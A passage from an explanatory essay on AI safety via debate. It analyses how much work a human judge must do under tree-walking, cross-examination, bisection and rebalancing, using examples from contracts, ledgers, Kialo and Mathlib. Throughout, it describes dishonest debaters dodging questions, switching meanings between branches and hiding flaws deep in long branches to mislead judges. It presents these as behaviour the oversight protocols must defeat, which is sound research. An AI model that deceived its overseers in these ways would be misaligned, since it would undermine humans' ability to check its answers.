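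The post considers having Alice write out the AI system's short version of the argument and expand only the step that Bob disputes. For illustration, if the short version had 1,000 steps and each expanded into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, Alice would write 2,000 lines instead of a million. The judge would still give one verdict. But Bob would have to identify the wrong step before seeing it expanded, so the method fails if neither debater can tell which step that is.

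Neither paper counts the time a person needs to understand the disputed step. Whether a cap covers late delivery may depend on how another clause defines "delivery", and a judge who sees only clause 14 could get it wrong. *Writeup* describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues told judges to concentrate on the final round but expected that they might need to read earlier rounds to understand the final claims. Their rules limited each argument to 250 characters. At that length, the eleven claims on a path through the running example would fill about a page. The reading grows with the depth of the tree, as the bit count does, but each level adds a sentence or two rather than one bit.

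These experiments used human debaters and short physics questions that are easy to get wrong, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates, in which the debaters could write what they liked, didn't work reliably even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The honest debater often knew where the flaw was but couldn't keep the debate on it.

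Barnes and colleagues then made each round focus on one claim from the previous round, as in the walk down a tree. Dishonest debaters responded by reinterpreting their earlier claims to suit whatever part of the argument was under attack. The proofs don't account for this, because they assume that each gate's value and each leaf's meaning are fixed.

The team addressed this problem with cross-examination. A debater could question copies of the opponent from earlier points in the debate, and the copies could not talk to each other. A liar had to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so the judge had to read only the answers that a debater chose to quote. In theory, cross-examination takes debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues say it also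 seemed to help in practice.

Even an hour-long verdict would take much less time than a full check of the running example, where the 1,024 leaves alone take about 34 hours at two minutes each. But the shorter check is useful only if the verdict is right, and in the early OpenAI debates an hour was often not enough.

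## Unbalanced trees and long chains of reasoning

All 1,024 leaves of the running example lie ten levels below the root, which is the minimum depth for a binary tree with that many leaves. But the same leaves could also form a chain, in which each claim rests on one leaf and one further claim. A bank ledger with an opening balance followed by 1,023 payments has this shape. The final balance is right if the last payment and the balance before it are right. That earlier balance rests on the payment and balance before it, and so on back to the opening balance. The opening balance and the payments are the 1,024 leaves, and the 1,023 later balances are the claims above them.

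| | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in a full check | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| Longest path, in levels | 10 | 1,023 |
| Average depth of a leaf | 10 | 512.5 |
| Bits read when walking down | 11 | 1,024 |
| Bits read in cross-examination | 13 | 13 |

A full check takes as many verdicts for the chain as for the balanced tree, because the number of verdicts depends only on the number of nodes. Walking down the tree is much slower in the chain. If the opening balance is wrong, Bob needs 1,023 picks to reach it, and the judge reads as many bits as there are leaves. With the 250-character limit from OpenAI's 2019 experiments, the claims along that path would fill more than 90 pages, compared with about one page in the balanced tree. Cross-examination still takes 13 bits, because the chain has as many gates as the balanced tree.

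Most real trees probably fall between these two shapes, since there is little reason to keep splitting a claim that is already easy to judge. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns published mathematics into proofs a computer can check. One agent tries to prove each lemma directly, and another breaks the lemma into simpler ones only if the first finds it too hard. Easy branches of the tree can end almost at once, while hard ones keep growing.

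### The longest branch and the hardest leaf

The average depth of an unbalanced tree is a poor guide to the judge's work. Suppose one leaf of the running example is too hard for the judge, and Alice expands it into a chain 100 levels long. The tree now has 1,124 leaves at an average depth of about 15, but its longest path has 110 levels.

Bob chooses the leaf where the debate ends, so the average path length doesn't matter as it would if the leaf were random. If Alice's claim is true and there is no flaw to find, he can still choose the long branch and hope that the judge loses track. If her claim is false, Alice can break it down so that the flaw is at the end of that branch. The protocol therefore has to work for a path of 110 levels, even if most paths are much shorter.

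Bob can also steer towards the hardest leaf. We can give each statement a difficulty score for this particular judge, scaled so that 1 is the hardest the judge can verify. The judge has to verify only the last statement on a path, so a path is as difficult as that statement. A tree is as difficult as its hardest path, because Bob will choose that one.

If 1,023 leaves have a difficulty of 0.1 and one has a difficulty of 1.2, the average is about 0.1 but the tree's difficulty is 1.2. Bob leads the judge to the hard leaf. If the rules give Bob the win whenever the judge can't confirm the final statement, Alice loses even though everything she said is true.

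Alice chooses the breakdown, so she will look for the tree whose hardest path is easiest. Writing d(p) for the difficulty of a path p, she can successfully defend a true claim when

min over trees T of (max over paths p in T of d(p)) ≤ 1

There must be at least one breakdown in which every path ends in something the judge can verify. A path can end in an inference, such as "these two subclaims together establish the claim above", because Bob can dispute inferences as well as facts.

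By this measure, length adds no difficulty, so the ledger is no harder to judge than its hardest single payment, whether it lists ten payments or a million. This is reasonable for a ledger, where each payment has its own receipt. In other chains, the last statement may depend on definitions fifty levels up, and that context counts towards its difficulty.

### Finding the mistake by halving

Bisection shortens the search along a chain by letting the debaters start in the middle. In the ledger, Alice states the balance after payment 512, and Bob says whether her mistake comes before or after that point. She then states the balance in the middle of the half he chose. After ten rounds they have narrowed the dispute to one payment, and the judge compares the balances before and after it with the bank's record.

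Suppose the opening balance is right but Alice's final balance is £40 too high, because she recorded payment 700 as £60 when it was £100. If she gives the true balance after payment 512, the second half starts from a right balance and ends on a wrong one. If she gives a false balance there, the same is true of the first half. Bob can always find a half like this, so Alice can influence where the dispute ends up but can't avoid it.

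In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any step-by-step computation, including one that puts some of its questions to a person. Let T be the number of steps and S the size of the working state, which is everything someone would need in order to carry on from a given point. In the ledger, the working state is just the current balance and the position in the list. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a debate that the honest side always wins, with these costs:

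- Each honest debater's running time grows at most in proportion to T log T.
- The judge's running time grows at most in proportion to S log T.
- The number of questions put to a person is a constant that depends on neither T nor S.

The proof follows the ledger example closely. An honest Alice runs the computation once and can then report any midpoint. An honest Bob has to rerun the disputed stretch each round, but that stretch halves every time, so he runs fewer than T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T steps in total. The judge checks that each midpoint is a valid state and that the last two states are one correct step apart. There are about log T midpoints, each of size S, which gives the judge's S log T.

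Bisection also requires much less writing than cross-examination. Alice gives ten balances instead of 1,023. For a computation of a billion steps, she would give about 30 states instead of a billion lines.

An opponent reduces the judge's time. When one AI system argues unopposed, the best method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes the judge time proportional to S² rather than S, multiplied by some power of log T. Like the method of Condon and colleagues, it builds on the PCP theorem and so can't include human judgement.

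But even a factor of S can cancel out the saving. A contract that lawyers amend 1,024 times is another chain, and its working state is the whole text. If the contract has 3,000 pages, a judge using bisection has to read ten midpoints, or 30,000 pages. If each amendment fits on one page, the judge could instead read all the amendments in 1,024 pages. For a chain of this length, bisection saves reading only if a state takes less than about 100 times as long to read as a single step. With a million steps, the limit is about 50,000 times.

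Cross-examination removes the dependence on S. Alice commits to every version of the contract, Bob names the amendment that went wrong, and the judge reads only the affected clause as it stood before and after that amendment. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the same model can answer with the earlier messages removed from its context, so separate copies of Alice aren't necessary.

In an ordinary argument, the working state is the list of everything established so far that a later step might use. The list is a single sentence if each step uses only the one before it. But if later steps keep returning to earlier results, the list can grow nearly as long as the argument, and a judge would have to read it in every round of bisection.

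### Rebalancing the tree

Alice can also turn the chain into a shallower tree before the debate starts, because the rule "all must be true" gives the same result however she groups the leaves. If she puts the first 512 leaves of the ledger on one branch and the rest on the other, then keeps halving each branch, the depth falls from 1,023 to 10.

Arguments that mix "all must be true" with "any one is enough" are harder to regroup. *Balancing unbounded fanin formulas* presents a result that Lozhkin proved in 1981 for formulas whose AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. A formula with d levels of gates and L leaves has an equivalent version with two-input gates whose depth is at most

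d − 1 + ⌈log2 L⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The ledger needs only one big AND gate, so d is 1 and the bound is 10, as before. With four alternating levels of AND and OR gates and the same 1,024 leaves, the bound is 13. Replacing each gate separately with a small tree of two-input gates could take 40 levels.

Lozhkin's bound doesn't help if AND and OR alternate all the way down the chain, because d is then as large as the chain's depth. Spira's 1971 method also covers this case. Brent (1974) worked on the corresponding problem for arithmetic expressions, which computers can evaluate faster in parallel if the expressions are shallow.

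The idea is to cut the chain in the middle. Call the whole claim F and the claim at the top of the lower half g. There are two ways for F to be true. The upper half may be enough to establish F even if g is false. Otherwise, g must be true and the upper half must establish F with its help. In symbols:

F = (F with g set to false) OR (g AND (F with g set to true))

This works because, in a formula made only of AND and OR, changing g from false to true can never make F false. Each of the three pieces has half of the original leaves, and Alice can cut each piece the same way. Each round of cuts adds two levels of gates, so ten rounds give a depth of 20. The judge then reads at most 21 bits when walking down the tree, compared with 1,024 before.

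A branching tree may have no claim that splits its leaves exactly in half, but it always has one with between a third and two thirds of the leaves beneath it. Cutting there takes more rounds than exact halving would, but the depth still grows only in proportion to log L.

Rebalancing makes the tree larger, because the upper half appears twice after every cut. Ten rounds can turn 1,024 leaves into 3^10 = 59,049, although only 1,024 of them are different. With Spira's original method, the size can grow with the square of the number of leaves. *Size-Depth Tradeoff for Boolean Formulae* (Bonet and Buss, 1994) gives a simplified proof that the size need grow no faster than n^α for any α greater than 1, where n is the original size. Repeated leaves add no work for a judge who follows a single path, but a judge who checked the whole rebalanced tree in the example above without noticing the repeats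 would have up to 58 times as many leaves to judge.

A more serious objection is that the new intermediate claims may mean nothing to a person. Suppose a contract covers late delivery if clause 1 holds and either clause 2 applies, or clause 3 holds and either clause 4 applies, and so on. After a few cuts, Alice has to defend claims like "clauses 321 to 352 would provide cover even if everything after them failed". The lawyers who wrote the contract never thought about those 32 clauses as a group and may not know whether the claim is true. In a branching tree, one claim can include several such assumptions about parts that earlier cuts removed.

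The leaves are still ordinary clauses, so the judge's final verdict is no harder than before. But the debaters must work out which of these strange claims are true, and they can't learn this from how people would judge the claims. Earlier rounds will also be little help to a judge who reads them for context. The ledger avoids this problem because "payments 513 to 767 are right" is clear.

### How lopsided real arguments are

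Kialo is a website where users build debates as trees. Each debate has a thesis at the root, and every other claim supports or attacks the one above it. *GraphNLI* (2022) uses a snapshot of 1,560 Kialo discussions from January 2020. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) uses another Kialo dataset, with 47,219 claims on 741 topics, or about 64 per topic. This average doesn't show how deep the trees are, because 64 claims could form a single chain or a roughly balanced binary tree of depth 5. *Who has the last word?* (2019) calls Kialo debates "typically balanced", referring to the mix of support and attack, not to the shape of the trees. In most of the trees, between 40% and 60% of the replies support the claim they answer.

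The deeper parts of these debates seem to receive less scrutiny. *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* (2024) collected Kialo arguments to train a model and kept only claims within seven levels of the root, because users had explored and refined those more. If this holds more widely, a dishonest debater could more easily hide a flaw deep in a long branch.

Kialo is only a loose guide to the trees in AI debate. Its replies are reasons for or against a claim, not subclaims that settle it under an agreed rule. The format also can't show how many claims different arguments share, because each claim replies to exactly one other.

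Formal mathematics provides much better measurements, since the software records every earlier result that a proof uses. Mathlib is the largest library of mathematics for Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each proof. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a version from February 2026 with 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries, and 8.4 million links between them. The longest chain of dependencies had 84 levels. A balanced binary tree with 308,129 leaves would have 19 levels, and a single chain of all the entries would have more than 300,000.

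Each entry depends directly on 27 others on average. Lean inserted about three quarters of these links automatically, so about seven per entry are visible in the source code.

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) found a greater depth, up to about 300 levels, in a version of Mathlib from October 2025. They built their graph differently and counted about 464,000 elements. Even at 300 levels, Mathlib is far shallower than a chain of that many elements, which would have about 464,000 levels.

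Aksenov and colleagues also measured how long each element becomes when every reference is replaced by the full text of what it refers to, down to the most basic terms. The typical length roughly doubles with each additional level of depth, as the number of leaves does in a balanced binary tree. In a chain like the ledger, another level would add only one leaf.

The elements as people write them hardly get longer with depth. Their median length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every level. This is encouraging for debate, because it suggests that a step near the top of a very deep argument need not be longer than one near the bottom. But a short statement can still require a lot of background. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* also reports that entries have a median of 7 layers of definitions beneath them and a maximum of 60.

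Mathlib's shape partly reflects its contributors' habit of dividing long proofs into named lemmas, which an AI system arguing for its own answer might not do. The software also affects the measurements. In one small example from Li, Peng and colleagues, a mathematician's plan for some basic facts about lists had four nodes, while the graph Lean recorded had seven. Chains of dependencies between files go 153 levels deep, deeper than those between individual entries, because using one result means importing its whole file. The longest file chain starts at a theorem about prime numbers and ends at a tool for checking the code.

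Both studies found a great deal of sharing. In the February 2026 version, 69,580 entries, more than a fifth of the total, depend directly on the fact that everything equals itself. Aksenov and colleagues cite a result about vector bundles that takes seven tokens to write and expands to about 10^48 basic terms. The longest element in the library expands to about 10^104. Written out as a tree, it would have far more leaves than anyone could check, yet the whole library contains fewer than half a million distinct elements.

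## Subclaims that several branches share

An argument that reuses claims is a graph rather than a tree, since one claim can support several claims above it. Mathematicians prove each lemma once and then cite it, so they can trust the longest element in Mathlib without checking 10^104 terms. Similarly, one clause of a contract defines "delivery", and dozens of others rely on it.

For example, an argument might have a root claim and, below it, 20 levels of two claims each, with every claim above the bottom level citing both claims on the next level down. That makes 41 distinct claims. The argument's tree includes a new copy of a claim each time another claim cites it, so the number of nodes doubles at every level. The tree has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves and 2,097,151 nodes in all, but its leaves are copies of only two claims.

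| Method | Human verdicts | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full check, repeating shared claims | 2,097,151 | about 70,000 hours |
| Full check, storing verdicts | 41 | 82 minutes |
| Debate along one path of 20 steps | 1 | 2 minutes, plus any reading for context |

The first checker would need about 35 years of full-time work. The second checker starts with the two leaves, writes down the verdict on each claim, and looks up that verdict whenever another claim cites the same claim.

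In the debate, Bob picks a branch 20 times and the judge gives one verdict, just as in a tree of the same depth. But sharing helps Bob, who has to know which claims are false to pick well and can now find out by evaluating 41 claims rather than two million. Storing verdicts therefore removes work, while debate mostly moves it to the debaters. Storing verdicts also makes debate less useful here, since a judge with 82 minutes could check the whole argument alone.

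### Why cross-examination benefits and rebalancing doesn't

The cross-examination bound, log2(number of gates) + 3, depends on the number of distinct claims, because Alice writes each gate's value once, however many other gates use it. The example has 39 claims above its leaves, so Bob needs six bits to name one and the judge reads nine. In the written-out tree, Bob would need 20 bits and the judge would read 23. Sharing saves the judge only 14 bits, but it lets Alice write 39 values instead of more than a million. Walking down takes 21 bits either way.

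Rebalancing cuts off everything below some claim, but in a graph other claims may use the same material. If Alice cuts the example at one of the two claims on level 10, the other still cites both claims on level 11, so the upper piece keeps all the levels below and barely shrinks. She would have to cut at both claims together and argue four cases: both true, only the first, only the second, or neither. With 50 claims on each level, she would have to argue 2^50 cases, about 10^15.

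Writing the graph out as a tree first doesn't help, because the tree would have 1,048,576 leaves and even perfect rebalancing would leave it at a depth of 20, the same as the example's current depth. Complexity theorists don't know whether every small circuit has an equivalent whose depth is only logarithmic in its size.

Bisection still works, because Alice commits to one case rather than arguing them all. With 50 claims per level, she states which of the 50 on level 10 are true, and Bob chooses the half of the argument that contains a mistake. Five rounds narrow 20 levels down to one. The judge looks at about 250 values, which is more than in cross-examination but far fewer than 10^15 cases.

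### Different answers in different branches

A judge who follows one path sees only one of the places where a shared claim appears. Alice can exploit this by answering the same question differently in different branches. Suppose a contract's payment terms are right only if "delivery" means arrival at the port, and its liability terms only if it means arrival at the warehouse, so they can't both be right. Whichever terms Bob attacks, Alice can choose the reading that supports them, and the path will end at a leaf that is true on that reading.

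Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their physics debates. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the spill depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which doesn't increase. The honest debater could try to explain the switch between the two meanings to the judge, but this was hard to do in a few hundred characters and didn't work reliably.

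Cross-examination deals with this ambiguity because Bob questions a copy of Alice that doesn't know which part of the argument he will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If the copy says that displacement means the ice alone, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long.

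One of their worked examples counts primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but 5 is counted twice because it is also in the lower half of the range. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 is left. Cross-examination makes the debater choose a definition before knowing whether the opponent will challenge the count or the way the range was split.

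The rules allow Bob to ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answers he likes. If Alice's copies choose between two answers at random, at least two of ten copies will contradict each other 99.8% of the time. If each copy has a 90% chance of giving the same answer, that falls to 65%. The rule also puts an honest debater at some risk, because if one honest answer in a hundred is a slip, Bob has nearly a 10% chance of getting a slip he can quote. A commenter on the write-up worried that a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest answers might differ.

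Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two. One partner waits outside, reads the debate only up to the disputed claim, and answers the same question. The other team wins if it can tell which answer came from the partner who hadn't seen the rest of the debate. They had not tested this. They also thought the full game might have no stable solution, because a debater has to be unpredictable to the opponent's copies while agreeing with its own. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, in which partners must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret.

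### How this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who would win by going through every possible debate one at a time, using only enough memory for a single transcript. Debate with copies that can't communicate can go beyond this limit, as a colouring puzzle shows.

Suppose a short program describes a map of 2^100 towns, about 10^30, and computes whether a road joins any two of them. Alice claims that the towns can be coloured with three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. Each town's colour is a subclaim that all its roads share. In an ordinary debate, Bob names a road and Alice gives its ends two different colours. She has to remember the colours she has already given, but Bob can ask about only a tiny part of the map, and she can choose each new colour to suit the questions so far.

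With cross-examination, Bob picks a road and asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the town at one end and another copy for the colour of the town at the other. Neither copy knows which road he has chosen. If the copies answer consistently, their answers form a table of 2^100 colours that Alice fixed before Bob asked anything. If the map can't be coloured, every such table gives the same colour to both ends of at least one road. Bob points to that road and the judge compares two colours.

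NEXP is the class of problems like this one, where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. The judge reads only the few entries of the proof that Bob selects.

Barnes and colleagues explain the result with an exponentially long computation whose states are too large to describe to the judge. If Alice describes the state at the midpoint only vaguely, Bob can't tell which half of the computation contains her mistake, because her description may fit a huge number of states. When he can ask fresh copies of Alice for any single bit of any state, their answers determine the whole computation, and he can repeatedly halve the disputed part until one step remains. This assumes that Bob knows what Alice's copies will say, which Barnes and colleagues justify by making the two debaters copies of the same system.

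Theorists had already studied how memory affects games of this kind, and *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) summarises the results. When both players see every move, the games reach PSPACE. When players can hide information from each other but remember everything they have seen, the games reach exactly EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. With forgetful players, the games can reach further, to a class that includes all of NEXP. The paper credits the last result to Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor, whose *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (1995) examines what a judge can learn from two very powerful players.

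This extra reach hardly adds to the judge's work, but it makes the debaters' work impossible, because no real system could settle the colours of 10^30 towns or search them for a bad road. When honest debaters are limited to a realistic running time, the cross-examination theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper covers computations of polynomial length, far short of NEXP. For real AI systems, the useful part of the result is that a debater has to give the same answer in every branch.

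### Three supports that rest on one study

Consistent answers don't make an argument's supports independent. Suppose three literature reviews each conclude that caffeine helps students learn, and the judge accepts the claim if any one of the reviews is right. If each review rests on a different study, and each study has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all three reviews are wrong 0.1% of the time. If they all rest on the same study, they are all wrong 10% of the time, so the second and third reviews don't reduce the risk of error.

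Sharing a study weakens an argument only where the argument relies on redundancy. When the claim needs all three reviews, sharing makes the argument stronger, because three different studies would all be right 73% of the time, while one study used three times is right 90% of the time.

A shared flaw is also easier to find. Suppose the debater says that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, and 30 of the 66 analyse the same dataset. If the dataset is faulty, that one error leaves only 36 good papers and the claim fails. But a challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has a 45% chance of choosing a paper that uses the dataset. Five runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching the error, compared with eleven when the false claim depends on 17 separate bad papers. However, the challenger has to trace the paper back to its data, because a judge who reads only the paper's own reasoning could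 pass all 30.

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of questions that Bob and the judge together must ask the human-judgement oracle. The proof has to assume that every leaf is a different question. Under that assumption, for a binary tree of depth 20 in which everything must be true, a checker needs at least 940,000 questions to be right 95% of the time. If the leaves only repeat the same two questions, as in the 41-claim example, two answers are enough. Their guarantee about Bob's chance of catching a false claim holds whether or not leaves repeat.

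The simplest way to prevent false redundancy is to make Alice list the shared study as a separate subclaim. The root then depends on both "the study is sound" and at least one of the three reviews, so everyone can see that a single error in the study would overturn the root.

### When a stored verdict can be reused

Human judgement complicates shared subclaims, because two people may disagree about the same study. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate for uncertain judgements, each new question to a person gets an independent answer. Suppose three in four raters would call a study sound, and three branches all need it to be sound. All three branches pass 75% of the time if they reuse one stored verdict, but only 42% of the time if each gets a fresh one.

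*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses this protocol as a test case. If Bob accepts Alice's estimate of how likely a person is to say yes, the protocol draws "yes" with that probability and records the answer for later steps to read. Branches that depend on the same fact should share one record, because asking three times makes one uncertain fact look like three. Several raters can contribute to that record if one opinion isn't enough.

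A stored verdict is reusable only if the claim means the same thing in every branch where it appears. "The cap covers late delivery" may be true under the main contract's definition of delivery and false in an annex that defines delivery differently. Barnes and colleagues let debaters label a piece of text with a number and cite the number later, which guarantees that the wording is the same, though its meaning may still differ.

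How much this costs depends on how far the context reaches. The table shows how many verdicts the 41-claim example needs if the meaning of each claim depends on the claims above it on the path:

| Claims above that affect the meaning | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| The one directly above | 79 |
| The nearest five | 1,023 |
| The nearest ten | 22,527 |
| The whole path | 2,097,151 |

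If the whole path matters, the checker can't reuse any verdicts and must judge the full tree. Alice can prevent this by writing the context into the claim, for example "if delivery means arrival at the port, the cap covers late delivery". Anyone can reuse a verdict on that sentence. But each condition makes the claim longer, and a claim with ten definitions may be too complex for a person to judge.

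## Incomplete trees and steps a human cannot judge

In every tree so far, the subclaims established the claim above them and each branch ended in something the judge could settle. Real arguments may not meet these conditions. A premise may be missing, so the conclusion can be false even when every subclaim is true. The debate may run out of rounds before it reaches a leaf. An argument that is short for an AI system may also become enormously long when broken into steps that a person can judge.

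### A missing premise

Suppose Alice's breakdown again leaves out the termination right the client wanted, so all 1,024 leaves are true but the contract is wrong. If Bob may only pick subclaims, every path he can take ends at a true leaf, so he loses even though he is right. To win, he must be able to dispute the breakdown step itself, and the judge must be able to rule on it.

The simplest way to allow this is to make the step a third subclaim, "the payment terms and liability terms cover everything the client asked for", which Bob can pick like any other. The tree then has 1,023 step claims and 1,024 leaves, so a debate can end in any of 2,047 places, which is also the number of verdicts in a full check.

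If the judge checks every step on the path, the running example takes up to ten extra verdicts, or eleven in total. A tree of depth d takes up to d extra verdicts. If Bob may instead stop the debate at the first bad step, the judge gives only one verdict, either on that step or on the leaf at the end of the path.

The extra verdicts are most useful near the top of the tree. The first step is on every path, so the judge could notice the missing right to terminate even if Bob didn't. But each of the 512 steps just above the leaves is on only two of the 1,024 paths. Bob would have to steer the judge to a gap there, and if he knows where it is, he can dispute it.

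Sometimes the judge can't tell whether a step is sound, so Alice has to break down the claim that it is. For example, she might say that the client's brief lists four requirements and that each falls under one of the two headings. If she had to break every step claim down as far as the ordinary claims, the tree would have a width of three, and therefore 3^10 = 59,049 leaves. A full check would take 59,049 verdicts instead of 2,047, but the debate would still take one.

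Li and colleagues are stricter about steps. They require an aggregation rule whose soundness people can easily verify, so the rule may reject a correct breakdown that is hard to verify, and Alice may then be unable to defend some true claims. They think the rule can still be useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid breakdowns. Their protocol needs human verdicts only at the leaves, but with a contract a person might have to check the breakdowns as well.

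People can easily miss a gap in a step even when they are looking directly at it. Ought (2020) tested this with claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported it with subclaims and short quotes. Another expert added quotes that undermined the steps. Judges evaluated each step without seeing the rest of the tree, and a tree passed only if all its steps did. The 49 largest trees had 207 steps in total, and judges gave 1,552 verdicts on those steps, about 32 per tree.

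Nine false claims passed under one of the scoring rules that Ought tried, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic take on history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes from the review, and no quote could show that something was missing. Ought suggested letting opponents explain their objections, but had not tried it. Bob therefore needs to be able to explain what is wrong with a step, as well as dispute it.

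### Whether every claim has a tree

Recursive methods rely on the factored cognition hypothesis. In its idealised form for debate, the hypothesis is that every question's correct answer has a tree in which the judge can verify every leaf. The steps in this tree count as subclaims too. This form is idealised because it assumes debaters strong enough to find the best tree and the hardest path through it. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the judge and the questions; for example, a lawyer can verify leaves that a layperson can't.

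A claim has rank 0 if the judge can verify it directly. It has rank 1 if the judge can't, but Alice can break it down into claims of rank 0. In general, a claim's rank is the depth of the shallowest tree that supports it and whose leaves the judge can all verify. The root of the running example has a rank of at most 10. Under the hypothesis, every correct answer has a rank, however high.

Some claims are hard to break down. In Ought's experiment, 12 true claims failed under the same scoring rule, and in six cases the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a convincing small tree. One review describes a film character who puts up with an old racist at work, then a driver with a smoking exhaust, then a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to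 help with such cases, but the experiment stopped at a depth of two.

The hypothesis also guarantees only that an honest Alice can win. If she lies and Bob keeps the debate on false claims, she can still win when the final claim looks true to the judge.

### When the debate ends before a leaf

A debate with k rounds can fully establish only claims of rank k or below. If a claim's rank is higher than k, the judge has to deal with everything underneath the last claim the debate reaches. The table shows how much that would be in the running example if the judge checked all of it.

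| Rounds of debate | Leaves under the last claim | Verdicts needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 8 | 15 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | about 2 hours |
| 0 | 1,024 | 2,047 | about 68 hours |

A judge who can't do this checking needs a rule for claims that remain unconfirmed. If the rule favors Bob, Alice may lose with a true claim because the debate was too short. If it favors Alice, she can hide a flaw below the point where the debate stops.

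The AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Rohin Shah argued online about whether a judge could accept some leaves of the tree without checking them. Demski wanted to justify debate without the factored cognition hypothesis. He accepted that a bad argument might fool the judge at first, but assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", a counterargument that would show the judge what is wrong with it.

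Shah replied that Demski's assumption led back to the hypothesis. For each claim, Alice could add a leaf giving the best defeater, and then answer that defeater. The judge can't verify that no better defeater exists, but if the debaters play optimally, Bob would have used any better one. His failure to do so is therefore evidence that the leaf is right.

Demski objected that the hypothesis requires the judge to verify the leaves, and that checking whether someone has played optimally is itself an extremely hard computation. As a counterexample, he supposed that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates. "Fish" is the true answer to what Plato ate, but nobody today could establish it with a tree of any size. Shah said that by a correct answer he meant one that an AI system could justify. Here, that answer would be that nobody can tell, and if Bob disagreed, Alice could challenge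 him to give a better answer.

Demski accepted that a judge with two optimal debaters has something like an oracle for these leaves, though he didn't accept the whole argument. Shah later conceded that Demski's assumptions didn't seem to imply the hypothesis. The judge can take a leaf on trust without doing any work, but only because Bob has already searched for a defeater. If Bob is a weak debater, his silence is little evidence that no defeater exists.

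They also disagreed about depth. Shah argued that if Alice has a finite tree and the debate has no length limit, she can always win by being honest, because each subclaim that Bob disputes brings them one level closer to a leaf. A debate limited to N rounds would work only if every question had a verifiable tree of depth N or less, which Shah presumed was false.

Demski answered that Bob might never dispute Alice's subclaims. If she says 2 + 2 is 4, he can say it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. He can defend that with the claim that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. After ten rounds he is claiming 2 + 12 is 15. Each step follows from the one before, but the chain can go on forever without reaching a leaf. If Alice asks which of her own subclaims is wrong, he can say her tree is too big for him to search.

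Shah preferred rules that make each side attack the other's argument, and thought it a bad sign if a debater couldn't. Demski's best reply was that an honest debater might know that an opponent's argument is wrong but still be unable to find the mistake in a large tree.

The depth-limited rules that Barnes and colleagues used at OpenAI didn't remove this problem. To be conservative, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection the debate followed. Demski pointed out that such a debater could always choose to stay in their own endless tree. Shah suggested following both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work. In the running example, that means two verdicts instead of one if the debate splits only once. If it split at every level, it would have 1,024 paths again.

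A rule that debaters lose if the judge can't confirm their final claim would also stop the endless chain, since no judge would accept that 2 + 12 is 15. But under this rule, honest debaters would also lose when their arguments are deeper than the limit. The number of rounds must therefore be at least the rank of the hardest claim an honest debater should be able to defend.

### Steps that only an AI system can judge

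An argument can be complete for the debaters while its leaves are still too hard for a person to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but wrote New York State laws that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them didn't know how much power they were giving him, because it depended on a few key phrases. An AI system might recognise the effect of such a phrase in one step, while a person might need to work through a thousand earlier laws and rulings.

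The post models this difference by adding a second oracle to the human one. This debater oracle gives the answers that the AI systems can reach in one step. Both oracles can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Whenever the human oracle answers "yes" or "no", the debater oracle gives the same answer, and it may also answer many questions that the human oracle can't. The model assumes that a program can break down any question to the debater oracle into steps that people can judge. A function gives the number of steps this takes for a question of a given length.

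Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the thesis holds, a version of an AI system's argument written in steps people can judge should be at most polynomially longer than the original. But the increase can still be large. If the original has a million steps and each expands into a million more, the full version has a trillion.

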